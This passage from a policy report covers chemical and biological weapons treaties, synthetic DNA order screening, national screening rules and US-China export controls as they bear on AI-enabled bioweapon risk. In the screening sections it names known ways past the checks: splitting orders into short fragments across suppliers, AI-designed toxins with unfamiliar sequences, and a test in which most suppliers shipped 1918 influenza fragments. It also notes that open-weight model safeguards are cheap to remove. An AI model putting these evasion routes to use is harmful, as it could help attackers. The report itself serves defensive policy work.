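|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| **Schedule 2** | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and also to make mustard gas | Companies declare quantities above a threshold, and members may not trade these chemicals with non-members |
| **Schedule 3** | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a war gas | Companies declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

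Each government collects declarations from its companies and passes them to the OPCW, which carries out routine inspections at a selection of sites. Inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and can take samples. The revised 2027 budget provides for 241 industry inspections, according to the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

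Inspectors can compare what goes into a chemical plant with what comes out and ask about any difference. CBW Events points out that this works poorly for living organisms because they reproduce and die. A few cells can grow into a dangerous quantity in days, so inspectors can conclude little from a missing gram.

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, but the host can cover sensitive equipment and limit where inspectors go. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. If an inspection found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and might face a similar demand in return.

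The chemical industry helped to design these rules and hosted trial inspections during the negotiations. It needed to repair its reputation, because Iraq had made the gas it used in the 1980s partly with ingredients from Western companies. American manufacturers also warned that they could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed outside the treaty and faced its trade restrictions. Drug companies had less to gain from the BWC protocol and more to fear, because a sample of the organism a company uses can contain its trade secret.

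Even then, the United States accepted inspections with conditions. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

The OPCW verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States was the last to finish destroying its declared stockpile, in 2023. Japan is still destroying weapons that its army abandoned in China. Experts discussed this work at an October 2026 conference, described in the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*. China and Japan have many other disputes, so this is a useful example of rivals cooperating on a narrow task with agreed checks.

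The inspectors have been less successful with weapons that governments hide. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and kept part of its arsenal secret. A good inspection system can therefore confirm that a country has destroyed what it declared but still leave much doubt about small undeclared programmes.

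The ability to count chemicals and the support of industry seem to have mattered more than trust in making the two treaties differ. Trust explains little of the difference, since much the same governments negotiated both. Timing also helped the CWC, which was concluded just after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow already wanted to get rid of ageing chemical stockpiles.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

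Neither treaty needs amending to cover a weapon that AI helps to design. Both go by purpose, so they ban any germ or poison made as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, fall under both treaties. Iran suggested in December 2025 that new biology with a large chemical component should be left to the Chemical Weapons Convention. CBW Events warns that if the chemical side likewise left this work to the Biological Weapons Convention, it would escape both treaties.

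Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) depend heavily on lists of chemicals, which take time to change. CWC members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, decades after Soviet chemists developed them. They agreed by consensus, based on separate proposals from Russia and from the United States and two allies, so rivals can update a list even during a bitter dispute. But if an AI model designs a poison outside the listed chemical families, a factory could make it without triggering a declaration.

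A list of dangerous AI models would go out of date even faster. Sarin is as toxic now as in 1993, but a model can become more dangerous after its release if someone retrains it or connects it to laboratory software, so inspectors would have to keep testing it. A limit on computing power is also cruder than a limit on nerve agent, because a large training run may produce a model that is useless for weapons, while a tonne of sarin is dangerous in itself.

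The bargain with industry would be harder to repeat for AI too. An inspector can check that a factory is not making mustard gas without learning how the company makes its ink, but checking an AI model as closely might require access to its parameters. Deleting a model file is also less final than destroying a chemical stockpile, because copies may remain.

The CWC's trade restrictions are a more promising precedent because they gave companies a reason to want their own government to join the treaty. Governments that control large markets could similarly refuse models that no qualified outsider has tested, which would not require access to anyone's secret programmes. But this would do little about open-weight models, because people can download those without buying anything.

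### The BWC talks and the American proposal

In 2022 BWC members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven topics, including verification, scientific developments and assistance. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would be "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

He did not explain how the system would work. AI could plausibly compare countries' declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and point out discrepancies. CBW Events warns that governments might have to train a shared system on classified information, which could leak, and that members might not trust a finding if nobody could explain how the system had reached it. Somebody would also still have to visit the suspicious laboratory, which would require a right of entry that AI cannot provide.

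The other powers have different priorities. In a November 2025 arms control paper, China called for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, which is closer to what Washington rejected in 2001. Russia also says it wants a binding agreement, but in late 2024 it stopped a plan for a special conference to create new BWC bodies for scientific advice and assistance. Thirty-nine countries, including the United States, signed a paper disputing Russia's argument. The European Union has submitted papers on verification and helps pay for experts from poorer countries to attend meetings.

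The working group's members had formally agreed on about half of the draft report by December 2025 and on more than 90% by August 2026. These figures overstate the progress, because all agreement is provisional until members accept the whole report, and the remaining text contains the hardest disputes. Members disagree about sanctions, export licences and whether new bodies should decide by consensus. Some countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment, while exporters insist on their right to refuse. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes this dispute as deeply contested.

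Iran and Russia raised the most objections in recent sessions, but the United States raised some too. In August 2026, less than a year after Trump's speech, it questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures in the section on verification. It also objected to letting donors that are not BWC members, such as the European Union, pay into a proposed assistance fund. The Netherlands replied that it would probably not contribute if the EU could not.

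The American reversal on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines is better evidence of rivalry. Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University developed these voluntary principles for scientists with an international network of science academies. The United States wanted BWC members to endorse them in 2022. In December 2025 it refused to endorse them in a text that mentioned no other guidelines, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference. China said that it could go no further than changing "endorse" to "acknowledge". The guidelines do not limit any country's weapons or reveal its secrets, so the dispute appears to be mainly about who gets the credit.

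The working group's last session is set for 7–11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. BWC members then meet on 14–16 December and will choose dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice.

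Even success in December would not produce inspectors, because the draft report would create another working group, which would meet for about 20 days a year to discuss verification. According to CBW Events, a new BWC organisation would be at least a decade away even if governments began negotiating a legal agreement now. AI companies may release several generations of models in that time.

### Consensus as a veto

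The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, show that these difficulties are not limited to biology. The 128 members of a UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva after 163 countries had called for negotiations. Russia disrupted the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It then refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Members settled for two years of work to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that may not be binding, though the UN's disarmament chief told reporters that a binding one was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Russia was not the only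 obstacle. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian article based on The Guardian's reporting, lists the United States, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, and China among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one. The consensus rule explains this outcome much better than rivalry between Washington and Beijing does, because it lets one determined country block everyone and lets less determined opponents avoid objecting openly.

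The BWC group has found a partial remedy. At Canada's suggestion, Meyer began in December 2025 to disregard any amendment that only one country supported. The group then set aside fewer paragraphs. This practice applies only to amendments, so a single country can still reject the final report.

### The OPCW and the war in Ukraine

The OPCW can decide by vote when its members cannot reach consensus. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russian objections, to let it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The year before, Russia had used its Security Council veto to end an investigation that could name the culprits.

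CWC members are now arguing over the alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine. The treaty allows police to use tear gas but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. In November 2026, Ukraine published a national report that concluded that Russia was using it this way. At the annual OPCW conference that month, Britain said the organisation's staff had confirmed that the report's methods met their own standards, and it called on the OPCW to identify those responsible. UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body* reports that the OPCW has also confirmed a toxic substance in samples from the front in the Dnipropetrovsk region, but a laboratory result of this kind does not establish who put it there.

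Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them. Its OPCW representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, says that Western governments are covering up Ukrainian crimes, according to *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：基辅的赞助者正试图掩盖乌方对俄罗斯人使用化学制剂的事实* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. An independent investigation would be the obvious way to test both sets of accusations.

At the same conference, Russia failed for the fourth year running to win a seat on the 41-member Executive Council. It received 46 votes, while Poland had 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Russia had lost by a single vote in 2023. *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (Теляшев, 2026) quotes Tarabrin's complaint that a politically united bloc now held more than a third of the seats.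 A bloc of that size can stop major decisions, which need a two-thirds majority. But NATO has only 32 members, so most of Poland's 117 votes must have come from outside it.

The OPCW still functions despite this dispute. Its Executive Council unanimously supported the revised budget and a decision to improve the analysis of biological toxins. Unanimity is easier with Russia absent, but both measures are useful and a veto would have done damage. In August 2026 the organisation verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions in Syria, whose new government has chosen to cooperate.

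The OPCW's work on AI is at an earlier stage. It held its first global conference on AI in Morocco in 2024, and its Scientific Advisory Board has since set up a temporary group on the subject. Britain wants members to prepare for AI before the next CWC review conference in 2028, and to use that conference to reform inspections substantially. AI could help inspectors identify unfamiliar chemicals and choose which plants to visit, and neither use requires inspecting anyone's AI models.

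### Who may investigate an attack

The BWC has no investigators, so the main way to investigate a suspected biological attack is the UN Secretary-General's mechanism. The General Assembly authorised it in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the next year. When a government reports an alleged attack, the Secretary-General can send experts and use laboratories nominated by member states. No Secretary-General has yet used the mechanism for a biological attack. It was last used in Syria in 2013, when investigators confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who was responsible.

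In October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other countries, including Iran, Belarus and Kazakhstan, asked the UN Secretary-General to organise a review of the rules and procedures of the UN mechanism for investigating chemical weapons use. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) notes that the core rules have not changed since the General Assembly approved them in 1990. The 18 governments argue that science has advanced since then and that terrorism has created new threats, according to the Chinese news report *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (闫, 2026).

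These arguments are reasonable. The rules predate cheap genetic sequencing, which investigators would now use to compare an outbreak strain with known ones, and they long predate AI-designed genomes. China has also taken part in the mechanism it criticises. It has nominated experts and laboratories, and it led exercises in 2022 and 2024 to test laboratories' performance.

The case against a review is that it could weaken the mechanism's greatest strength, which is that the Secretary-General can open an inquiry without a Security Council vote, so Russia, China and the United States cannot veto it. Once governments reopen the rules, any of them could ask that inquiries require the Council's approval or the accused country's consent, or ask for tighter control over who investigates. Russia faces accusations of using chemical weapons, so its interest in the rules is hard to regard as neutral.

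Experts revised some of the technical annexes in 2007 without reopening the core rules, and they could update them again to cover sequencing and AI. That would address most of the arguments made publicly for a review. If Russia and China rejected such an update and pressed for changes to how an inquiry starts, their critics would have much better evidence that they were trying to weaken the mechanism.

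### Treaty functions that still work

Scientific advice is probably the easiest treaty function to apply to AI, because experts can explain a risk without inspecting a rival. The OPCW already has a scientific advisory board. In August 2026 BWC delegates agreed that their proposed science body should report every year and could set up temporary groups on particular subjects. Such groups would suit AI. The delegates still disagreed about parts of the body's membership and whether it should work by consensus. Scientists often record both majority and minority views, but a diplomatic consensus rule could let one government suppress an unwelcome finding. Annual reports would be slow for AI, so the temporary groups would need permission to publish between them.

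Declarations are useful but limited. By December 2025, 117 of the BWC's 189 members (about 62%) had submitted that year's report on their laboratories and related activities, the sixth record year in a row. The reports are confidence-building measures, and members do not use them to judge whether a country is complying. Governments could voluntarily add which declared laboratories use biological design tools or let AI systems run experiments. That would reveal less than an inspection while still helping neighbours interpret an accident. In August, even the United States and Iran accepted the draft's section on these reports, after both had asked for more time.

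Assistance helps the laxest supplier more than any other function of the treaties. A government with few specialists can get help with writing laws, securing dangerous organisms and detecting outbreaks. Britain alone has given £3.85 million to the OPCW's work in Syria since the fall of the Assad government, and it pays for chemical emergency exercises in Africa. Disputes over export licences and over the EU's contributions threaten the BWC's planned fund. Until members settle these disputes, donors can pay for the same training directly, as several already do.

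After an AI-assisted attack, governments would need investigation most, and it is also the function most exposed to rivalry. For chemicals and toxins, the OPCW has laboratories, trained staff and a way to outvote a country that objects. For diseases, the Secretary-General has a list of experts but no standing inspectorate. Washington and Beijing could improve that list now by nominating more laboratories and joining the same test exercises, without accepting a new treaty or opening a military site. If their laboratories had already produced matching results on the same samples, either government would find it harder to dismiss the other's findings during a real outbreak.

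## Controls on synthetic DNA, chips and biotechnology trade

Governments can also block sales of dangerous goods without a treaty or foreign inspectors. The US Commerce Department, for example, requires export licences for certain fermenters because anyone trying to build a weapon could use them to grow anthrax. It also requires licences for advanced chips, which could train Chinese AI models, mostly to hold back China's technology industry and armed forces.

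One way to tell the two purposes apart is to ask whether the country that made a rule would want its rival to copy it. The United States would be safer if every Chinese company checked its orders for synthetic DNA, because an attacker would have fewer places to buy dangerous sequences. But a chip control works only as long as China cannot buy similar chips elsewhere or make them itself. The same officials often run both kinds of control and use the same legal language for them, so a government subject to one has some reason to distrust the other.

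### How a company screens a DNA order

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually orders it from a company, which makes it and ships it within days. A careful company first uses software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. One such program, the Common Mechanism, looks for sequences of concern and for the regulated organisms that an order most resembles, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A match often poses no danger, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives.

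The company also checks the customer. A basic check covers the buyer's institution, email address and delivery address (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*). If the sequence or the customer raises a concern, staff ask what the DNA is for and who has approved the work. They can then fill the order, refuse it or alert the authorities. The company keeps a record, which helps investigators trace a sequence later or discover that a customer refused by one company went to another.

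Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays some orders, and that a competitor that skips it may win the sale. He wants Congress to require screening.

Companies with roughly 80% of the world's capacity to make synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. But Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. These figures could both be right if the largest companies screen and hundreds of small ones do not. A typical order would then probably be screened, but an attacker could look for a small supplier that doesn't screen.

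Companies that screen orders can also miss dangerous ones. Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in the name of a made-up organisation with no laboratory. According to Zakaria and colleagues, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments that together would have been enough to reconstruct the virus's genome. The 36 included 12 of the 13 suppliers in the test that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members promise to screen. AI design tools make screening harder because they can produce a protein that works like a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence. Major suppliers have updated their software in response, but its performance on fragments of such sequences still varies.

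### The American policy of 5 November 2026

American screening of synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) used to rest on voluntary guidance. In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement policy with stronger enforcement. The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

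Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the *benchtop synthesisers* that make them in a laboratory, from approved suppliers. The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027.

Approved suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more bases, the chemical letters of DNA, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The 2024 framework had used stretches of 200 bases, with a change due in October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The organisations that run the screening software report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report any concerns they cannot resolve.

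NIST will do most of the technical work, including writing the standards, maintaining the list of dangerous sequences, and testing suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. These tests should be considerably better than letting companies vouch for themselves, given how many IGSC members shipped the influenza fragments. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

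Biologists have welcomed the policy but found several weaknesses, according to 王方 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the researchers behind the influenza test, worries that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 bases from different suppliers and join them together. To catch this, companies would need to compare their orders, and work on software for that has only begun. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, agree that new methods of joining short pieces have made gene-length screening insufficient by itself. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA security, and concede that screening could one day become less useful than they had hoped.

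The policy does not cover private buyers. NTI points out that a supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone but is not required to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This is probably the policy's most serious gap, because an attacker is unlikely to use a federal research grant. The policy would help against such a person mainly indirectly, if suppliers found it simpler to screen every order than to sort their customers into two groups.

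New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that many older machines are already in laboratories, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. She adds that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

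Congress could close the gap for private buyers. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' signatures are more informative because they, unlike the AI companies, would have to pay for the screening.

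### European, British and Chinese rules

The European Commission proposed a broader rule in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the EU may adopt in 2027. The table compares it with the American policy, British guidance and the situation in China.

| | United States | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Policy in force, phased in until October 2027 | Proposed law | Voluntary guidance from 2024 | No national screening rule |
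| **Who must screen** | Suppliers that sell to federally funded researchers | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the Union | Nobody, though the guidance covers both suppliers and users | Nobody, though some large companies do |
| **Benchtop machines** | New machines must refuse unauthorised jobs | Machines must have screening built in | Included in the guidance | No screening requirement |
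| **Maximum penalty** | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion | 5% of worldwide annual revenue | None | None for failing to screen |

If the EU adopts the proposal unchanged, a supplier in Germany will have to screen an order from a privately funded start-up, while a supplier in Texas may not have to. Like most differences between AI laws, this is a gap in coverage rather than a conflict between rules. The two systems could still differ over which sequences count as dangerous, and *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that such inconsistent requirements may burden suppliers.

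China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis companies, so its lack of a screening rule matters a good deal. ChinaTalk argues that parts of the Biosecurity Law could plausibly be read as calling for screening. The Chinese state already verifies the identities of most of its population, which would make customer checks easier. Two of the largest suppliers with links to China, BGI and GenScript, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Beijing has no obvious reason to oppose screening, since it would reduce the chance of another epidemic starting in China.

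### Common practice without a treaty

Suppliers of synthetic DNA in different countries can follow the same screening procedure even if their governments have no agreement. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard, ISO 20688-2, that includes screening requirements. ISO's members are national standards bodies, including China's. The standard is not legally binding on its own, but governments can write it into law and customers can require it in contracts.

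Small companies also need tools, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, provides the Common Mechanism as open-source software. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop it, and its hosts chose Switzerland so that it would not look like any one country's system. Chinese companies and experts have worked with IBBIS.

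Buyers' purchasing conditions give DNA companies a reason to screen orders. Suppose a DNA company in Kenya installs the Common Mechanism, adopts the ISO standard and pays an auditor to certify that it follows both. A university with American funding, a European drug company and a British charity could each decide to buy only from certified suppliers. The company would then gain customers by screening, even if no Kenyan law or international agreement required it.

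This could go wrong if the entry requirements are too high. In interviews that IBBIS conducted across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by their suppliers, mainly because few of those countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis. Zakaria and colleagues warn that suppliers outside the richest markets may give up if buyers demand the most advanced methods from the start. They recommend starting with a basic sequence check, simple customer checks and a named person to handle suspicious orders. These steps may not satisfy NIST, so a company that has made progress could still be shut out of the American market.

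A public list of certified suppliers helps honest buyers, but it also helps attackers narrow their search to suppliers not on the list. This conflicts with Monrad and colleagues' aim of keeping attackers unsure which suppliers would let a dangerous order through.

### Whether the American market can spread screening

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) makes the strongest claim for purchasing conditions. It estimates that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers that want these customers would have to meet American standards, so American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. The paper presents this as a substitute for diplomacy, since suppliers would comply for commercial reasons.

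The evidence for "roughly half" is thin. Mehta and Hopkins base the American share largely on a commercial market report about short pieces of DNA and RNA. For the larger figure, they cite Rocco Casagrande's remark that about 75% of American life-science research has federal funding, but that percentage does not cover foreign orders.

A rough calculation gives a lower number for the new policy. If American buyers make 35% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases and federal money supports 75% of those purchases, the policy directly covers about 26% of the world total. Even this is probably too high, because drug companies buy a lot of synthetic DNA without federal grants. For screening to cover half of world purchases, suppliers would have to extend it to many customers whom the policy does not cover.

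Suppose a foreign supplier makes a 10% profit on its sales, and screening costs 1% of the value of the orders it screens. The supplier does best by screening only the orders from its federally funded American customers, unless running two systems is expensive or the rules forbid it. If it has to screen every order to keep those customers, its choice depends on how much they buy. If they make up 5% of its sales, they bring in a profit worth 0.5% of its total revenue, which is less than the 1% it would cost to screen everything, so the supplier would rather lose them. If they make up 20%, they bring in 2%, and screening everything is worthwhile.

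Access to the American market gives large exporters the most reason to screen, but many of them already do. BGI joined the IGSC in 2017, seven years before the United States made screening a funding condition, so reputation or foreign customers' expectations must have mattered without an American mandate. Small suppliers with only local customers have no American sales to lose, and they account for many of the companies an attacker could buy from. A law covering the whole American market would strengthen the incentive for exporters but do little to influence companies that sell nothing there.

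Mehta and Hopkins also argue that market access reduces the need for governments to share information. That seems right for general standards, but not for information about particular suspects. A Chinese supplier could meet every American requirement and refuse a dangerous customer, but the next company that customer approached would not know about the refusal unless somebody told it.

### The Australia Group and China's objection

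Governments began coordinating export licences for weapons-related biology and chemistry long before synthetic DNA became cheap. Australia first brought exporting countries together in 1985, after Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran. The resulting Australia Group now has 42 member countries plus the European Union. It maintains common lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment, including some automated DNA synthesisers. Each member decides on licences for the listed items under its own law.

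When one member of the group refuses a sale, it notifies the others, which are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This makes it harder for a buyer to seek out the laxest supplier among the members. The group has no treaty or inspectors, and the United States and the European Union have cooperated within it through many trade disputes.

China is outside the group but has its own licensing rules for biological and chemical exports, which its officials say cover much the same goods. However, when a member such as Germany refuses to sell a fermenter to a suspicious company, it notifies the other members but not China, and China has no similar duty to warn them.

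China objects that a self-selected group of exporters should not restrict peaceful trade, and many developing countries agree. The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions both promise their members access to biology and chemistry for peaceful purposes. In 2021 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution sponsored by China on undue restrictions of this kind, with the United States and most of its allies opposed.

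The objection is more convincing about procedure than about principle. Importing countries have no say over the lists and cannot appeal against a refusal. But the BWC also forbids its members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, so exporters need some way to check their customers, and China checks its own. As a modest remedy, China and the Australia Group could exchange refusal notices for a short list of goods. China could do that without joining the group or accepting its right to write the rules.

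### Restrictions aimed at a rival

Newer export controls are easier to criticise for hampering peaceful development. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, changing the limits several times. A November 2026 rule deals with remote access, the use of such chips over the internet in someone else's data centre. Without such a rule, a Chinese developer that could not import a chip could rent time on one in a third country.

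The security case for chip controls is reasonable and partly concerns weapons, since slowing Chinese developers might also delay the open-weight models that answered most freely in CAISI's biology test. But the controls slow models that would help doctors as much as models that would help an attacker, and they hardly affect biological design tools, which need much less computing. Controls on remote access may also push Chinese developers out of foreign data centres and into domestic ones, where foreign operators could no longer notice a suspicious project.

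The American investment rules mix the two purposes most openly. On 26 October 2026 the Treasury proposed restricting American investment in certain foreign technology companies, according to National Law Review. Congress had named five sectors, including chips and AI, and the Treasury used its authority to add biotechnology. The proposed ban would cover work on dangerous agents and toxins already under export controls, and on new ones with similar effects. It would also cover vaccines, antibodies, biofuels, self-repairing materials and laboratory robots. The public has until 7 December to comment.

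Keeping American money out of a foreign toxin project is an ordinary precaution. Including laboratory robots on the list is defensible because they could eventually do much of the manual work that still holds novices back. Including biofuels is harder to explain, except as an effort to stay ahead in an important industry. Chinese officials who already suspect that Washington uses safety as a cover for competition could cite the list as evidence.

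The BIOSECURE Act, which Congress passed in December 2025, requires the White House budget office to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by December 2026. Federal agencies will then have to stop buying from these companies, and from contractors that use their products in federal work. Supporters want to protect Americans' genetic data and avoid depending on a rival for medicine. The worry about dependence is understandable, since China has used its control of other supplies as leverage.

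American restrictions can also affect allies. In June 2026 a suspension briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, in what ChinaTalk calls the "Fable ban", named after Claude Fable. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so users in other countries had more to lose. Keeping a very capable model in the United States until its safeguards are ready could be sensible, but a foreign hospital or company that has lost access once may prefer an open-weight Chinese model, which nobody can switch off.

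China has similar export controls. Since 2023 it has required licences to export gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and in April 2025 it added several rare earth metals. In October 2025 it announced rules that would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover some foreign chips made with American technology. It suspended the October rules a month later as part of a trade truce. China says its mineral controls protect national security, and some of the metals have military uses. But the controls followed soon after American restrictions, which suggests that Beijing also wanted something to bargain with.

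### How rivalry weakens safety controls

Measures against a rival can damage safety controls directly, in addition to any loss of goodwill. The Chinese company BGI, for example, has joined the IGSC and promised to screen its orders, as American biosecurity experts want Chinese suppliers to do. Early drafts of the BIOSECURE Act named BGI as a company of concern. If the final list includes it, BGI will lose federally funded business however well it screens, and the United States will no longer be able to offer access to that business as a reward for screening.

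Nearly all independent screening services are American, and Mehta and Hopkins want Washington to help them sell abroad. But under the new policy, verified screeners report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. A Chinese supplier that used one could therefore end up passing information about Chinese scientists to American law enforcement, which Beijing would be unlikely to allow. Screening software that runs on the supplier's own computers, with a neutral host such as IBBIS, would avoid much of this problem, if NIST were willing to verify it.

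Overlapping departmental responsibilities also make cooperation harder. The US Commerce Department administers the chip controls and includes NIST, which will run American screening of synthetic DNA. Chinese officials invited to discuss dangerous DNA sequences would therefore be dealing with the department that restricts their country's AI industry. China's Commerce Ministry likewise licenses exports of both rare earths and weapons-related biological goods.

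Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge that mistrust can stop countries from sharing information about suspicious customers. They mention an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas, whose discovery by federal agents led to calls for stricter measures against Chinese suppliers in particular. Every year since 2022, American intelligence agencies have also named China among the countries that pose a biological weapons threat. These concerns are a serious argument against treating all American restrictions as commercially motivated, but they apply much better to exports of dangerous equipment than to a safety check that would make Chinese companies more careful.

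There is some evidence that the damage is limited. Chinese suppliers have stayed in the IGSC through several years of chip controls, and the two governments agreed on the incident channel while those controls were in force. Nobody can measure how much further cooperation would have gone without the controls. Most plausibly, the restrictions make new arrangements slower and less ambitious, especially those that require companies to exchange names or data.

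ChinaTalk suggests a form of cooperation that needs little trust, in which each country takes a safety measure it wants for its own reasons and lets the other see that it has done so. The November policy is a partial example and would be a better one if it covered private buyers. China could respond with its own screening rule. Washington could then make the reward for doing so more credible by publishing what a Chinese supplier must do to sell ordinary DNA to American laboratories, and by not using screening records for trade enforcement.

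### What weakens if the United States acts alone

Synthesis screening is one of nine measures in a strategy that RAND (2026) published in August. Steph Guerra, its lead author, says the strategy focuses on events at least ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic and has several layers because an attacker might get past any one of them. The measures are meant to restrict information and materials, detect misuse early, and deter attackers by making an attack more likely to fail or be punished.

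RAND concludes that several of the nine measures would be less effective if the United States acted alone. Its announcement does not list them, but the way the measures work makes it fairly clear which would be weakened most.

| Measures in RAND's strategy | Likely effect of the United States acting alone |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for open-weight models, and managed access to sensitive AI systems (three measures) | Large loss, because users can download foreign models and tools |
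| Screening of materials and customers (one) | Large loss wherever foreign suppliers will ship without checks |
| Monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs (two) | Monitoring still works on American companies' servers, but shared warnings miss foreign models and suppliers |
| Early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks (three) | Response keeps most of its value at home, while warning and attribution suffer without foreign samples and data |

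The loss is probably greatest for open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says her team found that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. An American law could make domestic developers build more resistant models, if someone finds a way to do so, but it would not change the Chinese models already on people's computers. Restrictions on biological data have a similar weakness. Guerra proposes limiting access to the datasets most open to misuse to legitimate scientists, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that this could slow research. If another country published equivalent data, the restrictions would delay American scientists without delaying attackers.

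Detection also depends on other countries. An attacker might ask one company's model for advice, order DNA from a second company and buy equipment from a third. Each request could look harmless on its own, so only someone who saw all three would recognise the threat. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* reproduces RAND's conclusion that no single organisation can build the system needed to combine these signals.

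A worldwide database of suspicious customers would be hard to agree on, and a government could abuse it to watch dissidents or foreign scientists. A smaller arrangement could cover only DNA orders that a supplier has refused after follow-up. The supplier would tell other suppliers why it refused and give them enough detail to recognise the same order, with legal protection for sharing this in good faith. American and Chinese members of the IGSC already use a common screening protocol, so they could try this with a few dozen refused orders before either government had to approve anything larger.

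## Talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

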